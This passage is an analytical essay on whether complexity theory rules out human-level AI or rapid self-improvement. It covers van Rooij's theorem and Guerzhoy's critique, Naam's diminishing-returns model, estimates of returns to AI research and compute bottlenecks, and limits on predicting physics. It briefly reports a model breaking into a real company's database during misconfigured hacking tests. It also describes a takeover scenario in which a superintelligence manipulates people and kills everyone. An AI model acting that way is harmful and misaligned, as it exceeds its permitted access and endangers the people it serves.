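Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. Ingenia wanted a method that learns from human behaviour, but the reduction applies it to strings that may have nothing to do with people. A method could succeed on human behaviour and still fail on those strings. For the proof to work, Ingenia's method must learn from any source of examples that a fast program could generate, including ciphers. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some of these sources can't be learned by any fast method, but the proof doesn't address whether human behaviour is one of them.

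Human behaviour is highly structured. Records of chess games contain almost no illegal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are NP-hard. The switch-panel puzzle, for instance, has a fast algorithm whenever no rule names more than two switches.

The proof also uses no fact about people, so someone could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs" and reach the same conclusion. In 2012 a neural network learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. The right label was among its first five guesses for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

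Guerzhoy has a simpler example, learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is easy at any image size. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits, yet a learner that looks only at average brightness has to find just one number, the threshold between dark and bright. This example avoids an objection that a defender of the theorem could raise about ImageNet, which is that its photographs have a fixed size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations grow.

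Van Rooij and colleagues argued that real engineers face a harder task than Ingenia, who has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. But the proof makes Ingenia's task harder in one respect, because it requires a method that can handle every source of examples, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour.

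### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of that behaviour, which may not exist. In *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, Guerzhoy suggests that creativity may resist definition, and that general intelligence may too, so far as it includes creativity. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with programs that solve switch-panel puzzles. Some of these programs are excellent, even though no theory explains what makes them good. If the comparison is fair, the lack of a definition would delay the proof but not the engineering work.

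To rule out human-level machines, the proof would also have to show that no learner has built-in biases suited to human behaviour. A learner's biases are the kinds of pattern it tends to find first. The network that learned ImageNet detected small local features in the same way across the whole picture, which suits photographs. No learner is best on every possible source of data, but one with suitable biases can do very well on a particular source. Nobody knows which biases would suit human behaviour, or whether engineers will find them.

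The theorem covers only examples that a fast process could have generated, which is a reasonable restriction because people act in real time. Guerzhoy argues that this does not save the theorem, because the restriction still allows endless gibberish that no person would produce.

A more promising defence is that people can follow almost any procedure, including a cipher, so human behaviour must contain some cases that are hard to learn. But people have poor working memory and usually need pen and paper for long procedures. If the data include their notes, the procedure may become easy to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner, human or machine, can predict the coded messages, so failing to predict them doesn't make a machine less capable than we are.

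Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest cite the theorem as settled and don't discuss the objection in their main text. They expect the sun to die out before machine learning produces human-level intelligence. Even if the proof were sound, the theorem wouldn't be enough to support that forecast, because a hardness result doesn't establish how much computation is needed at the level of complexity that humans deal with.

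They also argue that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. Radboud University's report on the article gives the example of tide tables, which people used long before they understood the tides. This is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it is a separate matter from what the model can do.

Children also pose a difficulty for the theorem if it is read as a claim about people. They learn to behave like humans within a few years, from far less data than Ingenia could collect. So a learner with the right biases must be able to learn from such data, and children are born with those biases. One reply is that evolution supplied the biases, and that finding them was the hard part.

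### Evolution and luck

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and with limited resources. About 10³⁰ microbes live on Earth. If that many had each divided once a day for four billion years, life would have had about 10⁴² trials, enough to test every possible sequence of 70 letters of DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters. Blind search couldn't have found it without extraordinary luck, so perhaps evolution reached intelligence through a series of small, useful changes. Engineers might be able to do something similar.

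Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, poses a dilemma for sceptics. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P and NP differ. Since a physical process on Earth produced them, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ. But it is easier to reject the supposition itself. The human brain is a single object of a fixed size, and evolution could have found it even if there is no fast general method for finding intelligent programs.

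The other option is to accept that we were lucky, as a forum user called Squark does in *Computation complexity of AGI design*. Squark treats designing a mind as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the computation needed grows exponentially with the program's length. Evolution would then have had almost no chance of producing a mind on any one planet. In an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and observers would exist only where it had.

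There is a strong objection to treating evolution's success as evidence that the task is easy. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in 100 or one in 10³⁰, a large enough universe will contain observers, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Because this observation is certain under both hypotheses, it can't favour one over the other. Some philosophers hold instead that we should give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist, in which case our existence does suggest that intelligence evolves easily.

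Other facts about life on Earth are more informative, because observers could have existed without them. One commenter on Squark's post mentions dolphins, octopuses and some birds, which are clever without being close relatives of ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. If reaching an octopus's level of intelligence took extraordinary luck, we wouldn't expect it to have happened more than once on one planet. So any extremely unlikely step probably came later, between clever animals and us.

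Squark also considers timing. If a planet got through several very unlikely steps before becoming uninhabitable, those steps should be spaced roughly evenly, with a similar interval between the last step and the planet becoming uninhabitable. Squark expects the Earth to lose its trees in about 600 million years and its oceans in 1.1 billion, so an unlikely step a few million years ago would fit. But a last unlikely step at the origin of animals would fit about as well, so the timing is weak evidence about intelligence. Squark later called the post's treatment of observers "unforgivably oversimplified" but kept the conclusion.

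### What luck would mean for other species

Squark's post divides human intelligence into a "hard" module, which appeared by luck, and an "easy" one, which natural selection then improved quickly. Even if this is right and nobody could design the hard module from scratch, engineers could copy it from the brain and build a better version of the easy one. Another commenter points out that even if luck explains why the recipe for a brain exists, the recipe works reliably. Every child's brain grows from a single cell, by a process scientists can study.

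If intelligence takes enormous luck to evolve, technological species are very rare, but each of them has a working brain to examine. Suppose four in five eventually copy theirs. Then four in five build human-level machines, whether our galaxy contains a million such species or the nearest one is a billion light years away. Luck in evolution reduces the number of technological species without changing the proportion that build such machines, and "almost every technological species" is a claim about the proportion. That proportion would fall close to zero only if brains couldn't be copied either, so that each species needed the same luck that evolution did. The copies would begin close to their makers' level, and many might count as augmented makers rather than a separate machine civilisation.

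Training on human writing may already be a crude form of copying. A language model learns from what evolved minds have produced, including explanations, arguments and worked solutions, so it doesn't have to repeat evolution's search. The theorem about Ingenia would rule out this route to a human-level machine if it applied to human behaviour, but Squark's conjecture alone does not.

Progress in AI can test Squark's conjecture in a way that evolution's success can't, because observers must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether or not engineers there can do the same. If engineers needed a one-in-a-billion stroke of luck to get beyond narrow programs, we should expect to see them stuck. When Squark's post appeared, a commenter could still cite telling cats from dogs as something AI couldn't do reliably. Squark's own examples of tasks that needed real creativity, and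 that narrow AI failed at, were proving mathematical theorems and formulating theories of physics. Machines have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and have proved that VP and VNP differ. They may have needed human writing to do this, but nobody had to reverse-engineer a brain.

### Landgrebe and Smith's different objection

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level machines are impossible because computers can only run mathematical models, and no such model can match the human mind. They hold that the mind depends on a complex system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and changes its own behaviour. They argue that no equations describe such a system well enough to reproduce what it does, and that samples of its past behaviour don't help much because the pattern keeps changing. Their argument doesn't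 rely on complexity classes. On their view, more computing time would be useless because there is no adequate model to run.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine must model the brain to match its abilities. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, although nobody has equations for a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines do well at narrow tasks with fixed rules, and distinguish these from open-ended ones such as conversation. Their book, published a few months before ChatGPT, includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language. They could still say that present systems haven't mastered it in their sense. But machines can now do much more open-ended work without a model of the brain than they could then, and it isn't clear from the argument where that growth should stop.

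### Whether machines must be human-like to displace people

The theorem is about behaving like a person, and a machine can fail at that by performing better than people do. Van Rooij and colleagues count a behaviour as correct if humans might show it in the same situation. By that measure, a chess program makes a mistake when it plays a move no human would find. Claude arguably made one too when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no person had managed in 167 years. A machine could replace people without behaving like them, as tractors replaced horses on farms.

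By 2026 machines could also carry out long tasks in the world outside mathematics. One of them broke into a real company's database during Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests. Such systems may be decoys as models of the mind, but they can still compromise real data.

Some work does depend on being like a person, or at least on understanding people well. Negotiators have to anticipate how others will react, and many patients would rather hear bad news from a human doctor. People also cope with a huge variety of new situations, an ability that van Rooij and colleagues think machine learning can't reproduce. The hacking tests partly support their doubts, since one model kept treating real systems as a simulation despite growing evidence that they were real. Errors like that could keep people in charge of jobs where a rare mistake could do great harm. People would keep fewer of these jobs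 if machines made fewer serious mistakes than they did, even if the machines' mistakes were ones no human would make.

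## Whether hard problems slow self-improvement

The claim also assumes that if people build a machine as able as themselves, machines will go on to far exceed that level. The usual reason for expecting this is self-improvement, in which machines do the research that produces more capable machines. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1965. Ramez Naam, who argues against godlike machines on the grounds that most interesting problems are hard, replied that each improvement would be harder than the last, so the process would soon stall.

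### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He meant this partly as a warning, but he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea later called the singularity.

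The first step is sound if the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design. A better designer could then improve on it, and the improved machine could do the same. But a sequence can keep rising without getting far. The numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, where each step is half the size of the last, never reach 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI research, where Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs.

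The speed of improvement also depends on how long each round of the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. If ability doubles every generation and a generation takes a year, machines will be about 1,000 times as able after ten years. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. No real process could do that, because at some point the generation time can't shrink any further, but growth could still be extremely fast until then.

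### Naam's objection as a model

Naam's central claim, made in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, was that creating a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard as creating one of intelligence 1. The difficulty might grow as the square or cube of the intelligence level, or even exponentially. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, disagreed about the timing but compared the question to the Drake equation, with its string of poorly known probabilities.

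A reader named Paul Baumbart put several such rules into a spreadsheet, which Naam published. In it, intelligence meant the ability to do AI research, and a mind of level 1 could build one of level 2. Growth levelled off under almost every rule except direct proportion.

The model below is a reconstruction of that idea, and the spreadsheet may have differed in its details. Let the work needed to build a mind of level J grow as J to the power d. In one generation, a mind of level I can do an amount of work proportional to I. Since level 1 builds level 2, the work available to a mind of level I is enough to satisfy J^d = 2^d × I, so the next level is

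J = 2 × I^(1/d).

If d is 1, the level doubles for ever. If d is 2, a mind of level 2 builds one of level 2.83, which builds one of level 3.36, and the levels approach 4. A mind of level 4 can build only its equal, because 2 × √4 is 4. For any d above 1, the ceiling is 2^(d/(d−1)), the level at which a mind can build only its equal.

| d | Levels of the first four machines | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
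| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| 1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.31 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam is right that growth in this model levels off whenever d is above 1, but how reassuring this is depends on d. Lowering d from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the ceiling from 8 to about 2,000. If d is below 1, each machine improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than the last one did.

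*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Good never required endless growth, and that his cost estimates seem to assume diminishing returns. Where improvement stops relative to human ability matters more than whether it stops. A machine 2,000 times as good at AI research as its makers would be far ahead of them even if it could never build a better machine. Even a ceiling of four times their ability is hard to interpret, because the model doesn't cover what such a machine could do in business or war.

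### The work each generation inherits, and its hardware

The ceiling depends on the assumption that every generation designs its successor from scratch, but real researchers keep their predecessors' code, data and results. If a mind of level I has to do only the extra work of getting from its own level to level J, then for d = 2 the rule becomes J² = I² + 3I. The levels are now 2, 3.16, 4.41 and 5.72, and after ten generations the machine reaches level 14. Later generations each add about 1.5 levels, and there is no ceiling. This undermines Naam's claim that growth levels off, but growth is still much slower than doubling, so his case against a sudden runaway still holds.

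The model also holds hardware fixed, and Naam acknowledged that the spreadsheet left out the benefit of new hardware over time. Suppose the work a mind can do is proportional to its level multiplied by its computing power. In the original version with d = 2, a single thousandfold increase in computing power would raise the ceiling from 4 to 4,000. If computing power doubled with every generation, there would be no ceiling and the level would double each time, exactly as if d were 1.

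That would last only as long as the hardware kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. They also list reasons growth might slow, including shortages of power and capital, and local opposition, which helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Naam's objection is strongest if difficulty grows exponentially with the level. If each level doubles the work, the ceiling is 4, as it is for a square law. But a thousandfold increase in computing power raises it only to about 16, and hardware that doubles in power every generation adds only a little over one level each time.

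### Where the 70% comes from

In the first post, Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure follows only if a mind of level I builds one of level √I. A machine of level 2 then builds one of level 1.41, about 70% of its own level. But under the same rule, a team of level 1 could build only a machine of level 1, not the machine of level 2. If the team did build the machine of level 2, the rule must be 2 × √I, and the machine's successor has a level of 2.83, or 141% of the machine's own level.

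We could still get the 70% figure by giving the machine only a quarter of the time the team had, but that comparison would be unfair. In the corrected model, the figure measures how far the second step falls short of another doubling, since 2.83 is about 70% of 4, the level the successor would have reached if difficulty had grown in direct proportion. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also points out that a machine that failed to design anything better could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with very little computation.

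### Why NP-hardness does not supply d

Complexity theory alone does not settle the value of d, even though the difficulty of designing a mind could well grow exponentially. NP-hardness concerns how the work of solving a precisely defined problem grows with the size of the input, whereas d relates the work to the research ability of the resulting mind. To connect the two, we would have to know how much more able a mind becomes as the design problem gets larger.

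Imagine that designing a mind means making n yes-or-no choices, and that finding the best combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The value of d then depends on what one more choice is worth:

- If each additional choice doubles the mind's research ability, twice the work buys twice the ability, and d is 1.
- If it takes two additional choices to double the ability, doubling it costs four times the work, and d is 2.
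- If each additional choice quadruples the ability, d is 1/2, and self-improvement speeds up.
- If each additional choice adds only a fixed amount of ability, difficulty grows exponentially with the level, as Naam feared.

The search is exponential in all four cases. Designers also need only a combination that improves on the present machine, not the best one. So d is an empirical quantity, and it may change as research proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency. No amount of intelligence could make it more than twice as efficient, though other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude.

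### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists compare how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They define the returns to research as the number of times the technology's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the version of Naam's model where work accumulates, the returns are 1/d. If returns are above 1, each doubling of ability provides more than enough research for the next one, and progress can accelerate without more people or computers. If returns are below 1, progress slows down.

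*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates. The central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models, which would put d between about 0.5 and 1.2. All the ranges except the one for language models include 1. These values give little support to a square law, let alone exponential difficulty, but they mostly measure how much less computing a program needs to reach the same result. More efficient programs let a company run more copies of a machine, but it is a further assumption that enough copies can replace a more intelligent one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the process in such models an efficiency explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

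Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a machine does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do will limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. A lasting acceleration needs returns above 1 on both.

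Tadepalli estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023.

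When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also covers only the computing that runs automated researchers, not the computing needed for experiments or for training new models, either of which could be the real obstacle.

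Cunningham and colleagues set a different test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If returns to research are about 1, it also takes roughly 15% more research. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

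They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, so this was a compound gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The engineers probably overestimated their speed-up, which makes the shortfall larger. But the gain per point also seems to be increasing, so a past average could understate how strong the loop is today.

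The companies have published almost nothing about how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, which is the biggest gap in this calculation. The test could also mislead readers about succession. Cunningham and colleagues think machines may accelerate first at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as coding and mathematics, while progress elsewhere remains slow. Machines could then improve themselves rapidly without becoming much better at running companies or governments.

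### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

If AI research depends on large experiments, adding millions of automated researchers might achieve little without more chips to test their ideas. How much they would help depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other and below 1 when it can't.

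Suppose a company starts with equal amounts of labour and research computing, which are equally important to its research, and then increases its labour a millionfold without buying any chips. Its research output rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, but less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they looked at how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

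As leading models grow, an experiment close to their size requires more computing, so the important input may be the number of such experiments a company can run. When Whitfill and Wu defined the input this way, their estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. In that case an explosion with fixed hardware would require new ideas to become easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

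We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the researchers had to guess many of the wages and chip prices. Based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, they also assumed that every company's research computing was always one-third of what it used for training. The exact fraction wouldn't affect the result if it stayed constant, but a large change over time could make both estimates wrong.

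Researchers can also avoid some large experiments by extrapolating from small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but treat the benefit as fixed. If machines became steadily better at choosing and interpreting experiments, the same chips would yield more progress every year.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark, measured part of that skill by testing 20 AI models on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model only designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and last up to 120 hours in total.

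Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as those best attempts. On average, it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that had taken the expert 40. The 95% range for this ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and performance varied greatly between them. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

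The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this trend carried over to the leading companies, it would considerably weaken the compute bottleneck. But the quality of the models' final results, however much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The models also used fairly conventional methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the final solutions, and found none with a structural component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so this doesn't show that people were more original. But it leaves open whether the returns to research will fall once tuning and recombining known methods no longer produce improvements.

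TasteVal leaves out much of what research involves. Its problems came with a fast and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The models also worked with a single chip, far below the scale of a leading company's experiments, and didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

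Another benchmark suggests that judging research proposals is harder for AI models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that human researchers agree with one another 77% of the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, adding better experiments to the productivity gains already in it. In a company where machines direct all the research, progress would sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of the remaining inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen only for the higher values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They describe these results as naive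 extrapolations rather than forecasts, but the results do show how sensitive the outcome is to the last tasks people perform.

### What slow growth would mean over centuries

Naam's argument is mainly about speed. In an interview for Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he said he was completely convinced that machines smarter than humans are possible in principle, though much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believed. That position is compatible with succession, even if a machine civilisation takes 300 years to develop.

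Even modest growth produces large gains in that time. If machines' research ability grew by 2% a year, it would rise about 380-fold in three centuries. Under the square law, it would rise about 88-fold, assuming that work accumulates, no new hardware is added and a new generation of machines arrives every five years. Neither case involves an explosion, and people living through either might not notice a particular year in which machines pulled ahead.

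A ceiling could prevent this only if it were low enough to keep machines from replacing people. For example, if d were 3 and every generation started afresh on the same hardware, machines would never reach three times the research ability of the first mind in the series. Even below such a ceiling, cheap copies of merely competent machines could lead to gradual disempowerment.

The speed of growth does affect what happens to the makers. If an explosion took months, they might get only one chance to make their machines safe. Over centuries they would have more time to react, but they would also have to maintain their safeguards throughout. Dick's timetable runs to 1,000 years, which allows for far slower growth than Good had in mind.

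## Whether machines could design and predict without experiment

A machine far better than people at research would still have to learn facts about the world, but in some takeover stories it needs almost no experiments. It works out a decisive technology from the known laws of physics, predicts how people will react, and succeeds at the first attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky has described such a scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In it, the machine designs molecular machinery, gets people who don't know its purpose to make the first pieces, and eventually kills everyone within the same second.

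A computational physicist answered in an online essay that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to calculate with them. The essay begins with a problem from the physicist's field, then applies this point to brains and weapons.

### Why exact quantum calculations grow so fast

The problem is to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. In principle, anyone who knows which atoms a crystal contains and how they are arranged can find the gap by solving an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926.

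Electrons repel one another, so physicists can't solve the equation for one electron at a time. The full solution, called the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing N takes 10³ᴺ. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, so describing it takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers are redundant, but more than 10⁵⁰ are not.

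In the simple count, each additional electron multiplies the storage needed by 1,000, so a computer with 1,000 times the memory could handle one more electron.

### What the approximations give up

Physicists solve easier equations instead. The most popular method, density functional theory, tracks only how densely the electrons are packed at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid, however many electrons there are. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that this method would be exact if physicists knew one part of the energy formula, the exchange–correlation functional. This part covers the subtler quantum effects that electrons have on one another, and physicists have to approximate it.

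Density functional theory probably has no efficient formula that is accurate in every case. According to *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007), such a formula would give a fast method for solving every problem in QMA, the counterpart of NP for quantum computers, and therefore every problem in NP. But the proofs in this area rely on electrons in specially arranged magnetic fields, which ordinary molecules don't have. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) points out that a worst-case result shows that a limit exists, but not how far away it is.

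The essay compares two approximations. The simpler one treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud, and it often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. Its running time grows as the cube of the number of electrons. The other, GW, accounts more fully for how electrons respond to one another, but its running time grows as the fourth power. If these rates hold exactly, and the simpler one takes a minute for 100 electrons, the running times are roughly as follows.

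| Electrons | Simpler approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, which complexity theorists count as tractable, but a polynomial-time task can still take longer than recorded history. A computer 1,000 times faster would cut the time in the last entry to 19 years.

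Even GW is not very accurate. In the 2006 comparison that the essay cites, its best version missed diamond's band gap by 8% and zinc oxide's by 11%. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, tested newer versions on many more materials. The best had an average error of about 0.3 electronvolts, more than a quarter of silicon's gap of 1.1. They tried it only on crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and obtained results for only 101 out of 171, mainly because the others needed too much memory or processor time. Some of the error may lie in the experiments, since the method was accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements. GW still does not meet the essay's target, an error of at most 1% for any material.

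A rough prediction can still save much laboratory work. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate materials have the property an engineer wants, and that a simulation keeps nine of them and 5% of the rest. The engineer then has about 500 materials to test instead of 10,000. Physicists use simulations this way today, but the final choice still depends on the tests. Luise and colleagues note that such screening often passes too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

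### How far better approximations could go

Readers of the essay objected that the difficulty of an exact solution doesn't limit how good an approximation can be. One asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work on the problem. The physicist replied that there must be some limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and that nobody can assume a superintelligence would find a way round it. This is correct, but we can't assume present methods are near the limit either.

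The chemist Garnet Chan gives two reasons for optimism in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024). Distant parts of a molecule usually have little effect on one another, so a calculation can treat them almost separately. The lowest-energy states of real substances also tend to resemble a fairly simple state, which a computer can use as a starting point. Chan conjectures that improving on a good starting point takes only polynomial time in the size of the system and the accuracy required. Finding the starting point could still take an exponentially long search in the worst cases.

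A recent result on a bacterial enzyme fits this picture. The enzyme, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, contains a cluster of seven iron atoms and one of molybdenum. Some researchers thought ordinary computers couldn't simulate the cluster's electrons, and a simplified model of it became a standard test for future quantum computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the model's lowest energy on ordinary computers. They recognised that the task was mostly to rank a large number of fairly simple states (78,750 if each electron stays close to one atom), and used methods that needed little computation to eliminate most candidates before applying more demanding ones to the rest.

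The calculation's estimated uncertainty is around 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for useful chemical predictions. That figure relies on extrapolation, because the best energy from one of its two main methods was still almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate. The model also leaves out much of the real enzyme. So the calculation removed a supposed barrier but did not explain how the enzyme works.

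Machine learning has also done better than the essay suggested it would. The physicist reported that many colleagues dismissed machine learning, and noted that a program trained on approximate calculations reproduces their errors. Luise and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new functional, Skala, on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods that are much more accurate but need much more computation. On a standard set of chemical problems, Skala's error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, which is lower than that of leading methods that take longer to run but still well short of the goal. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 2.8 changes it by more than 100.

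Skala was trained only on atoms and molecules, so solids test how well it generalises. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, found that it predicted the band gaps of 15 solids about as well as widely used methods that take more computing. But in another test, it predicted slightly too little space between the atoms in all ten crystals. A designer who relied on it for an unfamiliar material couldn't know in advance how well it would perform.

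The essay described quantum computers as more promising, since they could represent a wavefunction directly. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) found no evidence yet of an exponential advantage across chemistry in general. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compared likely costs for seven chemical systems. Ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of them even if an hour on a quantum computer cost only $7,000.

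For some important tasks, the main obstacle is the number of calculations rather than the quantum part. To predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, a program has to follow both molecules and the surrounding water as they move. Chan estimates that this takes about 100 million energy calculations, so each would have to take about a millisecond for the simulation to finish in a day. Density functional theory is usually accurate enough for this but far too slow. Faster computers and better shortcuts would help, because the calculation is long rather than exponential.

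### Protein structure prediction as a test

Protein folding is the critics' favourite counterexample. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and the task is to bring together as many of the water-avoiding beads as possible. In 1998 theorists proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Trying shapes blindly would be hopeless even for a short chain, because 100 links with only three possible positions each would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes.

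Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second. They don't search through all their shapes, because natural selection has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. These proteins are special cases of the general problem, and they have regularities that a program can learn. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions on the chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

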